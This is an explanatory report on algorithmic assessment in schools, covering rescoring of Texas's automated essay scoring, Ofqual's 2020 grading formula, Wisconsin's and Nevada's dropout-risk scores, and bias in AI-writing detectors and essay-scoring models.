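The share of rescored tests whose scores go up sounds like an error rate. The table gives the figures Texas and its districts have reported.

| Who asked | Year | Number sent | Share that went up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2024 | more than 4,600 answers | about 43% |
| Dallas | 2025 | 5,420 tests | 35% |
| Alpine, a small rural district | 2025 | 79 tests | about 37% |
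| Arlington | 2025 | 4,370 requests | 25% in grades 3–8, 16% on high school tests |
| All of Texas | 2025 | about 21,600 tests | 28% by late July |
| Arlington | 2026 | 3,268 answers | 22% |
| All of Texas | 2026 | 64,489 requests | about 21% |

The counts may use different units. The state's total for spring 2024 was 2,758 requests, fewer than Dallas alone says it sent that year, perhaps because one request can cover several answers.

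Districts choose which marks to challenge, and the $50 fee gives them a reason to choose carefully. Someone who reads the low marks and challenges those that look unfair ought to be right more often than chance. As requests tripled between 2025 and 2026, the share that led to a higher mark fell from 28 to 21 per cent, as you would expect if districts had challenged their strongest cases first.

But a district could get figures like these without picking the right essays. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human markers gave the same total for ideas on about 54 per cent of essays. Their averages were so close that the human total must have been higher on roughly half of the other 46 per cent. A district that sent in essays at random would therefore have seen about 23 per cent go up on ideas alone, and probably more with conventions included. About another 23 per cent should have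 gone down, but Texas doesn't lower scores, so those errors would not have shown up in the results.

A person re-marking another person's essays would also have raised many scores. One of the engine's two models matched the marker it imitates more often than the two human markers matched each other, in every grade and on both traits. The other model did so in about half of those comparisons.

Of the scores raised on rescoring in 2026, software had given 58 per cent and people 42 per cent, although people mark only about a quarter of the answers. If districts challenged human and machine scores at the same rate, a human score was about twice as likely to be raised. The software sends people the answers that are hardest for it to score, so this doesn't show that people are worse markers, and the rescoring totals are difficult to use as a measure of the software's accuracy.

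The state describes the raised scores as a sliver of all the tests taken, which is misleading because nobody had re-marked the rest. In 2025 nearly 6,200 scores were raised out of more than 3 million tests, or about 0.2 per cent. To estimate how often rescoring would change a score, a state has to re-mark a random sample and count the scores that fall as well as those that rise.

In 2025 Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for re-marking, and 85 per cent went up, nearly 40 per cent of them by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Across the state, about 70 per cent of the third-grade tests that districts challenged went up, against 28 per cent for all grades. Careful selection and ordinary disagreement should affect every grade, so something else was probably going on, and Elizalde was right to ask what happened in third grade. The cause may have been the automatic zero for copying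 from the passage, because a person who overturned one could add several points at once. Third grade also had the widest gap between engine and human marks on any essay in 2024, with the engine 0.10 of a standard deviation lower on conventions, but that was within the accepted limit and on a different essay question. Re-marking a random sample of the 2025 third-grade essays would show whether the engine had marked them low in general or only failed on the few hundred that Dallas picked out.

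David DeMatthews, a professor of educational leadership at the University of Texas, told The Austin Chronicle that the rescoring results worried him but were not decisive evidence that the engine was lowering scores. He was more concerned about whether the state would keep monitoring the engine over the years, saying that "people stop checking."

### The fault in Massachusetts

The Lowell essay whose mark changed from zero to six was one of about 1,400 marked wrongly on the 2025 state tests, out of some 750,000, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*. The state said this affected one or two pupils in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts is an average of nearly ten each.

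The Lowell teacher noticed the problem in mid-July, when districts can query preliminary results. Cognia, the testing contractor, investigated and had the affected essays re-marked. The state said the fault was fixed by early August and described the cause only as a temporary technical issue.

People also mark 10 per cent of the state's essays as a check on the engine. If the errors were spread at random, about 140 of the wrong marks should have been among those 75,000 essays. They would barely have changed the average mark or the overall agreement between the engine and the human markers, since fewer than two essays in a thousand were wrongly marked. Listing the largest gaps between the two marks might have caught the errors, because a zero from one and a six from the other usually means a mistake. Crocker-Roberge, the Lowell official who re-marked the essays, suggested that checking one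 in ten may not be enough for results that matter this much. Checking more would help, but looking for extreme gaps in the essays that people already mark would cost less.

A sudden fault like this seriously harms a few pupils, but it is relatively easy to spot because a teacher who knows the child can see that the mark is absurd. A steady bias does less harm to each pupil, but it can affect many more and is harder to spot. If the Massachusetts engine had marked one essay in ten a single point too low, it would have affected 75,000 pupils, more than 50 times as many as the fault did. Hardly any teacher would have complained, because each mark would have looked reasonable. A random sample would have revealed the bias, since the engine's average would have been a tenth of a point below the human one. A state therefore needs complaints and a search for extreme gaps to find faults, and a random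 sample to find bias.

Sudden faults also occurred long before AI marking. In 2000 the company that marked Minnesota's state mathematics test gave wrong scores to more than 47,000 pupils. It wrongly told 7,930 of them that they had failed, and 54 pupils in their final year were wrongly denied diplomas. Bowman (2000) reported in *Minn. Extends Testing Contract Despite Scoring Mistakes* that the state then extended the company's contract by a year.

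### New questions in New Hampshire and New Jersey

New Hampshire returned to human markers in 2024 as a precaution, not in response to errors like these. Gibson reported that the engine had not been trained on the state's new questions, and that the human marks from that year would be used to train it.

In spring 2026 New Jersey introduced new tests and planned to have an engine again mark most of the writing. According to Government Technology, the engine was to be trained on human marks from practice tests that pupils took in October and November. Pupils may not try as hard in a practice test as in the real one. The Texas Education Agency reduces that risk by retraining its engine on essays from the live test.

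Cambium expected people to mark about a quarter of the New Jersey answers. That is more than enough to check whether the practice essays were a good enough guide, provided that some of those answers are chosen at random. If people marked only the answers that the software flagged as unusual or borderline, they would miss the essays that the engine scored wrongly with high confidence.

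## Continuous assessment: ability and risk inferred from school records

A state test gives a pupil one set of marks a year. Other software works from a continually growing record of practice answers, absences, test results and moves between schools. Some of it estimates what a pupil knows today, and some forecasts what grade she would get or whether she will finish school.

### How practice software updates its estimate

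Many tutoring programs use Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994, according to the survey *Knowledge Tracing* (2022). The method treats a skill, such as adding fractions, as something a pupil either has or has not learned. After every answer it recalculates the probability that she has learned it, using four numbers:

- the prior, which is the probability that she had learned the skill before the question
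- the slip rate, the probability that a pupil who has learned it answers wrongly anyway
- the guess rate, the probability that a pupil who has not learned it answers correctly
- the learning rate, the probability that a pupil who has not learned it does so while working on the question

After a correct answer,

new estimate = prior × (1 − slip) ÷ [prior × (1 − slip) + (1 − prior) × guess].

Suppose the prior is 0.5, the slip rate 0.1 and the guess rate 0.2. Of 100 such pupils, 50 have learned the skill and 45 of those answer correctly, while 10 of the other 50 guess correctly. So 45 of the 55 correct answers come from pupils who have learned the skill, and the estimate after a correct answer is about 0.82. Only 5 of the 45 wrong answers come from pupils who have learned it, so the estimate after a wrong answer is about 0.11. The software then adds an allowance for learning. With a learning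 rate of 0.1, a pupil who answered correctly gains a tenth of the remaining 0.18, which brings the estimate to about 0.84. This becomes the prior for the next question.

*Learning meets Assessment* (2018) explains that tutoring software uses these estimates to decide when a pupil has mastered one skill and can start another. If a program requires a 0.95 probability of mastery, two correct answers in a row are enough in this example, even before the program allows for learning.

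### When the guess or slip rate is wrong

Suppose each question offers only two choices, so the real guess rate is 0.5, but the software is still set to 0.2. After two correct answers, it calculates a 0.95 probability that the pupil has learned the skill, when the right figure is 0.76. About one in four of the pupils it moves on would not have learned it.

A slip rate set too low does the opposite harm. A pupil who reads English slowly may know her fractions and still misread three questions in ten. If the software assumes a slip rate of 0.1, one wrong answer lowers its estimate of the probability that she knows fractions from 0.5 to 0.11, when it should fall only to 0.27. Ignoring any learning between questions, she then needs four correct answers in a row to reach 0.95, while a classmate who starts at 0.5 and makes no slip needs two.

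*Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024) notes that the standard method uses the same slip, guess and learning rates for every pupil, which makes errors like these likely. The rates can also depend on how a question looks. *StanBKT* (2026) compared questions in a neutral layout with others whose colours or spacing were incongruent. The guess rate was 0.082 lower with incongruent colours and 0.058 lower with incongruent spacing, while most effects on slips were weak or uncertain. If incongruent colours lower the guess rate from 0.2 to 0.118, a correct answer should raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.88 instead of 0.82. The error is small for one answer but recurs with every question in the same layout.

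One remedy is to give each pupil her own rates. *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2022) proposes starting with a range of possible rates for each pupil and giving more weight to those that fit her answers across all the skills she practises. The software would still misjudge an unusual pupil until she had given enough answers to show that she was unusual.

The best argument for continuous assessment is that errors become less frequent as answers accumulate. With a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2, judging pupils on a single question gives the wrong result for 10 per cent of those who know the skill and 20 per cent of those who don't. If the software asks five questions and looks for at least three correct answers, those figures fall to about 1 per cent and 6 per cent, provided that one slip doesn't make the next more likely. A mistake also does little harm, since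 it usually leads to some needless practice and the pupil's next few answers can correct it, which isn't possible after a bad morning in an exam hall.

Exams test some things that practice software may miss, such as whether a pupil can still add fractions months later or combine that with other skills. The standard version of knowledge tracing assumes that pupils never forget. Once a program stops asking a pupil about a skill, it gets no new answers that could lower its estimate of that skill. Practice at home also has low stakes. If it decided who went to university, many more of the answers would presumably come from a parent or a chatbot.

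### England's cancelled exams in 2020

England had no running record of this kind to use when the Education Secretary cancelled the summer's exams on 18 March 2020 because of Covid-19. The cancelled exams included GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18 and which universities use to choose students. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to produce grades for pupils who had not taken the exams.

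Ofqual asked schools to judge the grade each pupil would most likely have got in each subject and her rank among her classmates. Schools sent in more than 5 million of these judgements by early June. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) describes how Ofqual used them.

The teachers' grades were generous and would have raised the share of A-level grades at A*, the highest, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would do on a good day. Ofqual worried mainly about fairness between schools, because a pupil with a strict teacher would lose out to an equally good pupil with a generous one. Research also suggested that teachers are better at ranking pupils than at predicting their grades. Ofqual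 therefore kept the teachers' rankings and, for most classes, replaced their grades with calculated ones.

For each school and subject, the calculation predicted the share of pupils who would get each grade or better:

predicted share = c + r × (q − p).

The term c is the share of the school's pupils who got that grade or better in recent years. Ofqual calculated p for the school's past pupils and q for the class of 2020 from their earlier exam results, using the national relationship between those results and later grades. The term r is the proportion of pupils with earlier results on file, in the past years or in 2020, whichever is lower.

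In Ofqual's worked example, 42.7 per cent of a school's past pupils got a B or better. The national relationship gave 38.3 per cent for those pupils and 43.7 per cent for the class of 2020, which had slightly better earlier results. With r at 0.89, the predicted share was 42.7 + 0.89 × (43.7 − 38.3), or 47.5 per cent. The class had 35 pupils, so 17 got a B or better. The pupil the teachers ranked 17th got a B and the one ranked 18th got a C, whatever grades the teachers had proposed. The pupil in last place got a U, which is a fail, because a few of the school's earlier pupils had failed. Ofqual then adjusted the boundaries between grades nationally, which moved the pupils nearest a boundary first.

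A pupil's own earlier results affected her grade only as part of her class's earlier results. If a school had 20 pupils in a subject and no A* in recent years, none of them could get an A* before the national adjustment unless the class's earlier results raised the expected share of A*s by at least 2.5 percentage points.

The formula is unreliable for small classes, so Ofqual gave more weight to the teachers' grades there. It measured class size by the harmonic mean of the 2020 entry and the total past entry, an average that falls nearer the smaller number. Pupils kept their teachers' grades if this was below 5, the formula alone set the distribution if it was above 15, and Ofqual mixed the two in between. A class of 8 with 24 past pupils has a harmonic mean of 12, so the teachers' grades got a weight of (15 − 12) ÷ 10, or 30 per cent.

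Because teachers' grades were generous, this rule favoured subjects and schools with small classes. In music, where 69 per cent of schools had small entries, the share of grades at A or above rose by 16.5 points from 2019. In mathematics, where 9 per cent had small entries, it rose by 0.8 points. By type of school, the share rose by 4.7 points at independent schools, which tend to teach in smaller groups, and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual likened the gaps between types of school to those of a typical year, but no type's share had changed by more than 1.9 points between 2018 and 2019.

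### Ofqual's accuracy tests and the reversal

When Ofqual published the A-level results on 13 August, 39.1 per cent of grades, about 281,000, were lower than teachers had proposed. Of all grades, 35.6 per cent were lower by one grade, 3.3 per cent by two and 0.2 per cent by three or more. Only 2.2 per cent were higher. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of final grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but one grade can decide whether a university honours an offer.

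Before choosing the formula, Ofqual had tested it by predicting the 2019 grades and comparing them with the real ones.

| Subject | Pupils whose predicted grade was exactly right |
|---|---|
| GCSE English language | 75% |
| GCSE mathematics | 74% |
| GCSE history | 56% |
| GCSE music | 39% |
| A-level biology | 66% |
| A-level religious studies | 57% |
| A-level drama | 53% |
| A-level French | 50% |

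Predictions were within one grade for more than 90 per cent of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, leaving out schools with fewer than 10 entries, and in 12 of 22 GCSE subjects. Ofqual pointed out that normal exams produce errors too. The chance that its formula gave the exact grade was broadly similar to the chance that an ordinary marker gives a script the same grade as a senior examiner would.

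That is a fair comparison for the formula, but the tests assumed that schools had ranked every pupil correctly. In 2020, errors in teachers' rankings added to the formula's errors. A forecast of 17 grades at B or above could be exactly right for a class even if five of those grades went to the wrong pupils.

Comparing the two kinds of error by percentage also leaves out that a marker's mistake concerns something the pupil wrote, which another marker can reread. Pupils in 2020 had no exam script to re-mark, and the formula could lower a strong pupil's grade because earlier pupils at her school had done badly. Under the teachers' grades, her result would have depended on how generous her teacher was, which she couldn't control either, but the teacher had at least seen her work.

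Ofqual also found no evidence that the process had introduced bias. Its annex *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that the adjustments were similar across social groups overall. At A and A* the gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off pupils, and at lower grades it was larger for poorer ones.

Pupils protested, and Ofqual gave way four days after the results came out. Every pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020), and the same rule applied to GCSEs. This resolved the grievance of pupils whom the formula had marked down, but it caused the grade inflation that the formula was meant to prevent. At least 37.7 per cent of A-level grades were now A or above, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019. Pupils whose teachers had graded strictly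 gained little and drew little public attention.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin also forecast results for individual pupils, but years in advance and with the aim of changing them. In 2012 the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System, or DEWS, which estimated the chance that each pupil would graduate from high school on time. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* lists its inputs, which included absences, suspensions, changes of school, test scores and "a combination of student demographic attributes". Those attributes included race, sex and family income. DEWS compared each pupil with earlier pupils and gave a score from 0 to 100.

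It then added a margin of error, usually about 3 points either side. It rated a pupil high risk if the whole range lay below 78.5, low risk if it lay above, and moderate risk if it included 78.5. Twice a year, schools received a list with each pupil's name in red, yellow or green.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared the labels given to about 215,000 eighth-graders (around age 14) with what happened to them.

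| Label | Share of pupils each year | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | about 11% | under 70% |
| Moderate risk | about 6% | 83% |
| Low risk | about 83% | nearly 97% |

The labels were useful for sorting pupils, since a high-risk pupil was about ten times as likely as a low-risk one not to graduate on time. But a red label was usually wrong about an individual child, because more than two-thirds of the pupils who had one graduated on time. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) puts the errors at nearly three-quarters, which must refer to predictions that a pupil would not graduate. The list also probably missed between half and two-thirds of the pupils who did not graduate on time, based on the shares in the table and the state's overall graduation rate.

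The department told schools that a score of 60 meant that 60 per cent of similar earlier pupils had graduated on time. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores consistently understated pupils' chances. About 80 per cent of non-White pupils with a score of about 60 graduated on time, as did about 80 per cent of White pupils with a score of about 35.

Because of that difference, a school that helped pupils with the lowest scores first would have reached White pupils before non-White pupils who were just as likely to drop out. The Markup reported a different disparity, that DEWS was wrong at significantly higher rates for Black and Hispanic pupils than for White pupils.

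Both findings can be true if The Markup's rates are shares of the pupils who graduated. In 2019–20, about 94 per cent of White pupils and 75 per cent of Black pupils in Wisconsin graduated on time. Suppose that in each group, half of the pupils who would not graduate got the red label, and 30 per cent of the pupils with the label did not graduate. Among 1,000 White pupils, 70 of the 940 who graduated would have been labelled, or 7 per cent. Among 1,000 Black pupils, it would be 292 of the 750 who graduated, or 39 per cent. Labelled pupils in both groups would have the same chance of graduating, yet a Black pupil who was going to graduate would be about five times as likely to be labelled as a White pupil who was.

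### Whether the scores helped anybody

A red label might be worth its errors if it brought pupils help they needed. To find out, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just either side of the line between moderate and high risk, a method called a regression discontinuity design. These pupils were nearly identical, and small chance differences in their data decided which label they got, so any difference in graduation was probably due to the label.

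Pupils just inside the high-risk group were 4.8 percentage points more likely to graduate on time than those just outside it, but with 1,888 pupils near the line, the confidence interval ran from −2 to +11.6 points. At the line between low and moderate risk, the estimate was 2.2 points, with an interval from −2.7 to +7.1. The study therefore found no measurable effect on graduation but could not rule out a large one. A gain of 5 points would equal the gap in graduation rates between schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The method also doesn't measure the effect on pupils with very low scores, who might have gained more than those near the line.

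Schools may not have done much with the list. The department recommended starting with the high-risk pupils and offered training, and about two-thirds of districts used the system regularly. But the department gave no firm guidance on how to act on a score and did not systematically collect data on what schools did, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

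Randomised trials of other early-warning systems have found modest benefits. Perdomo and colleagues describe one with 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools that got a system had slightly less chronic absence but no fewer suspensions or low grade averages, and a year is too short to observe graduation. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that such a trial also found a fall in course failure.

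Perdomo and colleagues doubt that schools need individual scores. Five schools accounted for a tenth of Wisconsin's dropouts. Once the researchers knew a pupil's school and district, adding the pupil's own test scores, absences and discipline record improved the prediction only slightly. They argue that the state could have done as much good by helping pupils in the schools and districts with the worst prospects, without labelling anybody. Their argument assumes that the help works about equally well for any pupil who is not already very likely to graduate, and they warn against applying it to places very unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City. A counsellor in one of those five schools with time for 30 pupils out of hundreds would still have to choose which ones to help.

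Two Black pupils at Cudahy High School, near Milwaukee, learned of the system from a Markup reporter. Maurice Newton, who worked three jobs while taking college courses, said the words "high risk" did not motivate anyone to graduate. Mia Townsend wanted the state to use its data to improve the schools in "higher-risk" areas, which is close to what the researchers recommend.

In October 2023 the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told districts that it was pausing DEWS and a similar system for college and career readiness. It took the scores off its dashboards and told schools to use local data. According to the department's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*, 92 per cent of pupils graduated on time in 2024–25, the highest rate since the state adopted its current measure in 2009–10. DEWS was still running when those pupils were in eighth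 and ninth grade, so the rate doesn't show that the scores were useless.

### Nevada's use of a risk score to allocate money

Nevada uses a similar forecast to allocate school funding, and was the first state to include a machine-learning measure of need in its funding formula, according to WestEd (2025), a research organisation that evaluated the scheme. The company Infinite Campus, which runs the state's pupil records system, gives each child a GRAD score between 50 and 150, which Education Week (2024) describes as working "like a credit score". A low score means a low chance of graduating. A 2023 law defines at-risk pupils as the fifth of pupils most in need of help to graduate. In practice, these have been pupils who scored 72 or less, The Nevada Independent reported. Their districts get an extra 35 cents for every dollar of basic funding, based on scores on 1 October.

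The change concentrated the money on far fewer pupils. Nevada had previously identified at-risk pupils by family income, and about 272,000 of them shared $67 million, or roughly $250 each, according to the Nevada Department of Education. In 2023–24, the first year of the new score, about 63,000 pupils shared $198 million, or roughly $3,100 each. Much of that increase came from a decision to spend more, and the state could have spent the extra money on pupils from poor families.

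Allocating money is arguably a better use for a group forecast than labelling children. A district's funding depends on how many of its pupils fall below the line, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in a state's average marks. But a fixed line makes the total unstable. In Washoe County, which includes Reno, the number of pupils who qualified fell from 4,912 to 3,147 in a year, and the funding from $15.4 million to $10.4 million. A district can't easily hire a counsellor with money it may lose the following autumn. The line is also defined to include the lowest fifth of pupils, so the statewide count would hardly change if every child in Nevada became more likely to graduate.

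Educate Nevada Now's *Hope for Systemic Support for At-Risk Students Reduced to Triage* objects that a pupil who improves with the extra help can rise above the formula's cutoff and lose the funding. Infinite Campus uses 70 or more factors, including lateness, changes of address and immigrant status, and a state lawmaker has questioned why Nevada should allocate money with an algorithm that the public cannot inspect (Great Basin Sun's *Lawmaker questions why state is using secret algorithm*).

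WestEd viewed the score more favourably than its results. It found that the score overlapped closely with older signs of need, such as disability, learning English or being in foster care, and targeted need more precisely. Maths and English results had improved overall in the schools that got the money, but the gains were smaller among pupils the score marked as at risk. Nevada's school funding commission took up the findings in November 2025.

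## Which pupils bear the errors

Wisconsin's dropout scores were wrong more often about Black and Hispanic pupils than about White ones, and other systems may spread their errors unevenly too. Software may check more of one pupil's writing than another's (unequal exposure), or misread one pupil's way of writing more often (unequal accuracy). Adults may also respond differently to the same alert, sending a counsellor to one pupil and a police officer to another (unequal response). Each problem needs its own remedy. A better classifier, for example, wouldn't reduce the monitoring of a pupil whose only computer is the school's, or change what her principal does with an alert.

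### Pupils with only a school device

Pupils who use school systems more get more false alerts, even when the monitoring software is equally accurate for everyone. If the software wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000, a pupil who does everything on her school laptop, and whose writing and searches come to 2,000 items a year, gets about two false alerts a year. A classmate who does most things on his own laptop, outside his school account, and puts only 200 items a year through the school's system gets about one every five years.

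The Center for Democracy & Technology has found that poorer, Black and Hispanic pupils rely more on school-issued devices. Elizabeth Laird, who directs the center's work on equity, said that other pupils "can essentially opt out of some of this tracking", according to LAist's *AI, Other Education Technology Can Infringe On Rights Of Students, Report Warns*. In the center's 2025 survey, 90 per cent of teachers whose schools monitor pupils said that the monitoring covered school-issued devices, and only 29 per cent said that it covered personal ones.

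A pupil whose family buys a laptop can still be monitored, because some software follows the account. A phone may not be private either. In the group's 2023 survey, 51 per cent of pupils who had charged a phone from a school device said that school software then began syncing with it, though some may have mistaken an ordinary prompt for monitoring. No district seems to have published its alerts by family income or race, so it is still an inference, though a fairly safe one, that pupils who are monitored more get more false alerts.

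### Dialect and identity in safety alerts

Software that looks for threats and abuse usually learns from examples that people have labelled, and the labels can reflect prejudice. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English. When the researchers told the human labellers which dialect a tweet was probably in, they labelled fewer African American English tweets as offensive.

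*AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) tested newer language models on texts in African American English and standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to convict them in hypothetical criminal cases.

Neither study tested school software, and tweets differ from homework. But Gaggle trained its classifiers on its own reviewers' labels, and prejudice entered the tweet classifiers through their labels. A company could check for this problem by writing a few hundred messages in both dialects and comparing the number of alerts. No company seems to have published such a test, and the Lawrence school district had no records about checking Gaggle for bias.

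A word list can single out a group more directly. The Center for Democracy & Technology warned in 2022 that monitoring software may include search terms such as "gay" and "lesbian". With such a list, a pupil who searches for a gay support group sets off an alert. Companies revise their lists, so the warning may not describe today's products.

### AI-writing detectors and second-language writers

The best-known evidence of unequal accuracy comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of 91 essays by second-language writers for the TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language. They flagged only 5 per cent of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Of the TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector and 18 by all seven.

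The likely reason is that writers with a limited English vocabulary choose common words, which lowers a text's perplexity. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, and the share flagged fell sharply to 12 per cent. When they had it simplify the words in the American essays, the share rose sharply to 57 per cent. Both sets now contained some of ChatGPT's writing, so the detectors were responding more to vocabulary than to authorship.

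The comparison between the two groups of writers is weaker. The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese online forum and the American ones from an essay-scoring competition, so the writers differed in age, topic and purpose as well as first language. Most of the detectors also relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023) concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to say that detectors were biased, but added that bias would not be surprising in software that uses perplexity.

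Later tests of the leading detectors have mostly not repeated the result. GPTZero reports no false positives on the same 91 TOEFL essays, or on a larger test set that included English learners. Adamson states the finding in the title of *Turnitin's AI detector shows no statistically significant bias against English Language Learners*. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin did find a significant difference in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Jiang and colleagues at ETS built their own detectors for GRE essays, which identified AI-written essays with close to 100 per cent accuracy, and found no evidence of bias against non-native speakers.

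GPTZero and Turnitin tested their own products. Liang's essays have been public since 2023, so a company could have adjusted its software to them. Finding no errors in 91 essays is also consistent with a true error rate of about 3 per cent. The ETS detectors had the advantage of being trained on essays written for the same exam. Even so, these results together make it unlikely that the best detectors still have anything like the gap found in 2023.

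Other detectors can still wrongly flag a lot of human writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts written by non-native speakers between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT. Four detectors that rely on simple word-probability statistics flagged nearly all of the manuscripts. Binoculars, which is more elaborate, flagged almost none, and Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25 per cent. The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, and there were no native speakers' manuscripts for comparison, so these rates alone can't establish bias.

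However, the researchers had each manuscript from before and after a native speaker edited it, so they could compare versions with the same author and content. Editing reduced the share flagged by a detector called MAGE from 17 to 8 per cent, but raised the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT from 25 to 32 per cent. That rise is the opposite of what would be expected if detectors simply penalised non-native English. A pupil who gets help with her English may therefore become more or less likely to be accused, depending on which detector her school uses.

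English learners made up about 10 per cent of American pupils in 2019, according to CDT (2023), a brief from the Center for Democracy & Technology. At that rate, a school of 1,000 pupils would have about 100 English learners. If a detector wrongly flagged a quarter of their essays, it would produce about 25 false accusations on a single assignment.

English learners may also have more reason to use AI, and Karr and colleagues warn that detectors add to the risk for those who translate with it. A pupil who drafts an essay in Spanish and has a chatbot translate it into English has done the thinking and much of the writing, but a detector may correctly identify the English as AI text. The evidence is thinner for autistic pupils. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* describes only anecdotal reports from before its own study that people and detectors mistake autistic writing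 styles for AI.

### Essay marks by race and first language

Gaps between groups in machine marking date back to engines that counted features of the writing. On the GRE, ETS found that its e-rater engine gave higher marks than human readers did to test-takers from mainland China, and lower marks to African Americans. Ramineni and Williamson, two ETS researchers, reported in 2018 that this had not harmed anyone's final score, because ETS used e-rater only to check a human mark. They noted that human readers seemed to work through a series of rules while e-rater added up weighted features, and that either method could have been at fault. ETS has since revised the test.

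Results for language models are mixed:

- *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) compared eight models' marks with human ones. Seven showed little difference in error between Asian and non-Asian writers or between younger and older ones, although on commentaries and suggestions various models had gaps of up to 5 per cent.
- *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025) trained an older kind of language model on middle school pupils' science answers. It found no bias against English learners when the training data held at least 1,000 of their answers to a question, but possible problems with only about 200.
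- *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) gave GPT-4o more than 25,000 pupils' essays. The model could often infer whether English was the writer's first language, and its marks for non-native speakers had larger errors when it inferred this correctly.

The GPT-4o result weakens one argument for machine marking, that an engine can't be biased by a name it never receives. The engine may still be biased if the writing itself reveals the pupil's background.

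An engine can also disadvantage a group by being too strict about one thing, such as grammar. When its instructions gave only the names of the traits, the best model that Kucia and colleagues tested marked English learners' essays an average of 0.66 points lower than human markers did on a five-point scale. An engine like that might have little effect on a class with no English learners. The study did not compare learners with native speakers marked on the same rubric, so it doesn't show how large the gap between the two groups would be.

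### Telling bias from a real difference in writing

If one group gets lower marks than another, the engine may be biased, or the group may write less well in English. Researchers usually separate the two by comparing writers who got the same mark from human markers. If the engine's marks for those writers still differ by group, it may be responding to something other than quality.

The largest recent study of this kind is *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026). Gayed trained Gemma 3, a freely downloadable model, on 480 marked essays and had it mark 12,100 TOEFL essays, 1,100 by speakers of each of 11 languages. The public data include only a broad human rating of low, medium or high for each essay. Once the model's marks were sorted into the same three bands, they matched the human ratings for 78 per cent of the essays.

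Within each band of human ratings, the model gave higher marks to speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. On a scale of 0 to 5, the gap was 0.21 points among low essays, 0.33 among medium ones and 0.30 among high ones. Of the essays that people had rated low, the model rated 51 per cent of the European group's as medium, but only 34 per cent of the East Asian group's. The mix of languages in the training essays did not explain this. Korean speakers had written 56 of those essays and Spanish speakers 52, but the model marked Korean speakers low for their band and Spanish speakers high.

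Gayed points out that the model may be biased or detecting real differences that the broad bands hide. The medium band covers human marks from 2.5 to 3.5. If German speakers' medium essays really averaged 3.2 and Japanese speakers' averaged 2.9, a perfect model would show a gap of 0.3 within the band.

Gayed's figures make this innocent explanation more plausible. Human markers rated 61 per cent of German speakers' essays high, and German speakers also got the largest boost from the model within each band. Japanese speakers, with 17 per cent rated high, tied for the lowest marks within bands. The two rankings are almost the same across all 11 languages, with a correlation above 0.9. Hindi speakers did well on both measures, and Italian speakers, despite being European, got no boost. This pattern would be expected if groups with more strong writers also had more essays near the top of each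 band.

It isn't proof, because the model could be giving higher marks for habits of style that are more common in the groups that do well. Liu, Qi and Lu, whose 2025 study Gayed summarises, also found that a different model was most generous to German speakers, but they used essays from the same collection. ETS could settle the matter by releasing the original half-point marks, or somebody could pay people to mark a sample again.

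A grading engine could match human marks perfectly and still be biased, because the human markers may share its bias. Researchers can test for this by changing only the feature they suspect of affecting the marks, as Quinn did with the names on a child's story. They can also compare the marks with another measure, such as the pupils' later grades in English.

### What adults do with an alert

Most of the evidence on unequal response comes from the Center for Democracy & Technology's 2022 surveys. The table draws on the center's brief on pupils with disabilities and on figures for LGBTQ pupils that Government Technology reported.

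| What people said | Group | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Teachers of pupils with disabilities: they get an alert at least once a week | 48% | 32% |
| Teachers of pupils with disabilities: police contacted a pupil at their school over an alert | 50% | 37% |
| Pupils with physical disabilities: they don't share their true thoughts online because of monitoring | 65% | 44% |
| Pupils with learning differences: the same | 61% | 43% |
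| LGBTQ pupils: a counsellor contacted them about their mental health | 46% | 30% |
| LGBTQ pupils: police contacted them over fears that they would commit a crime | 31% | 19% |

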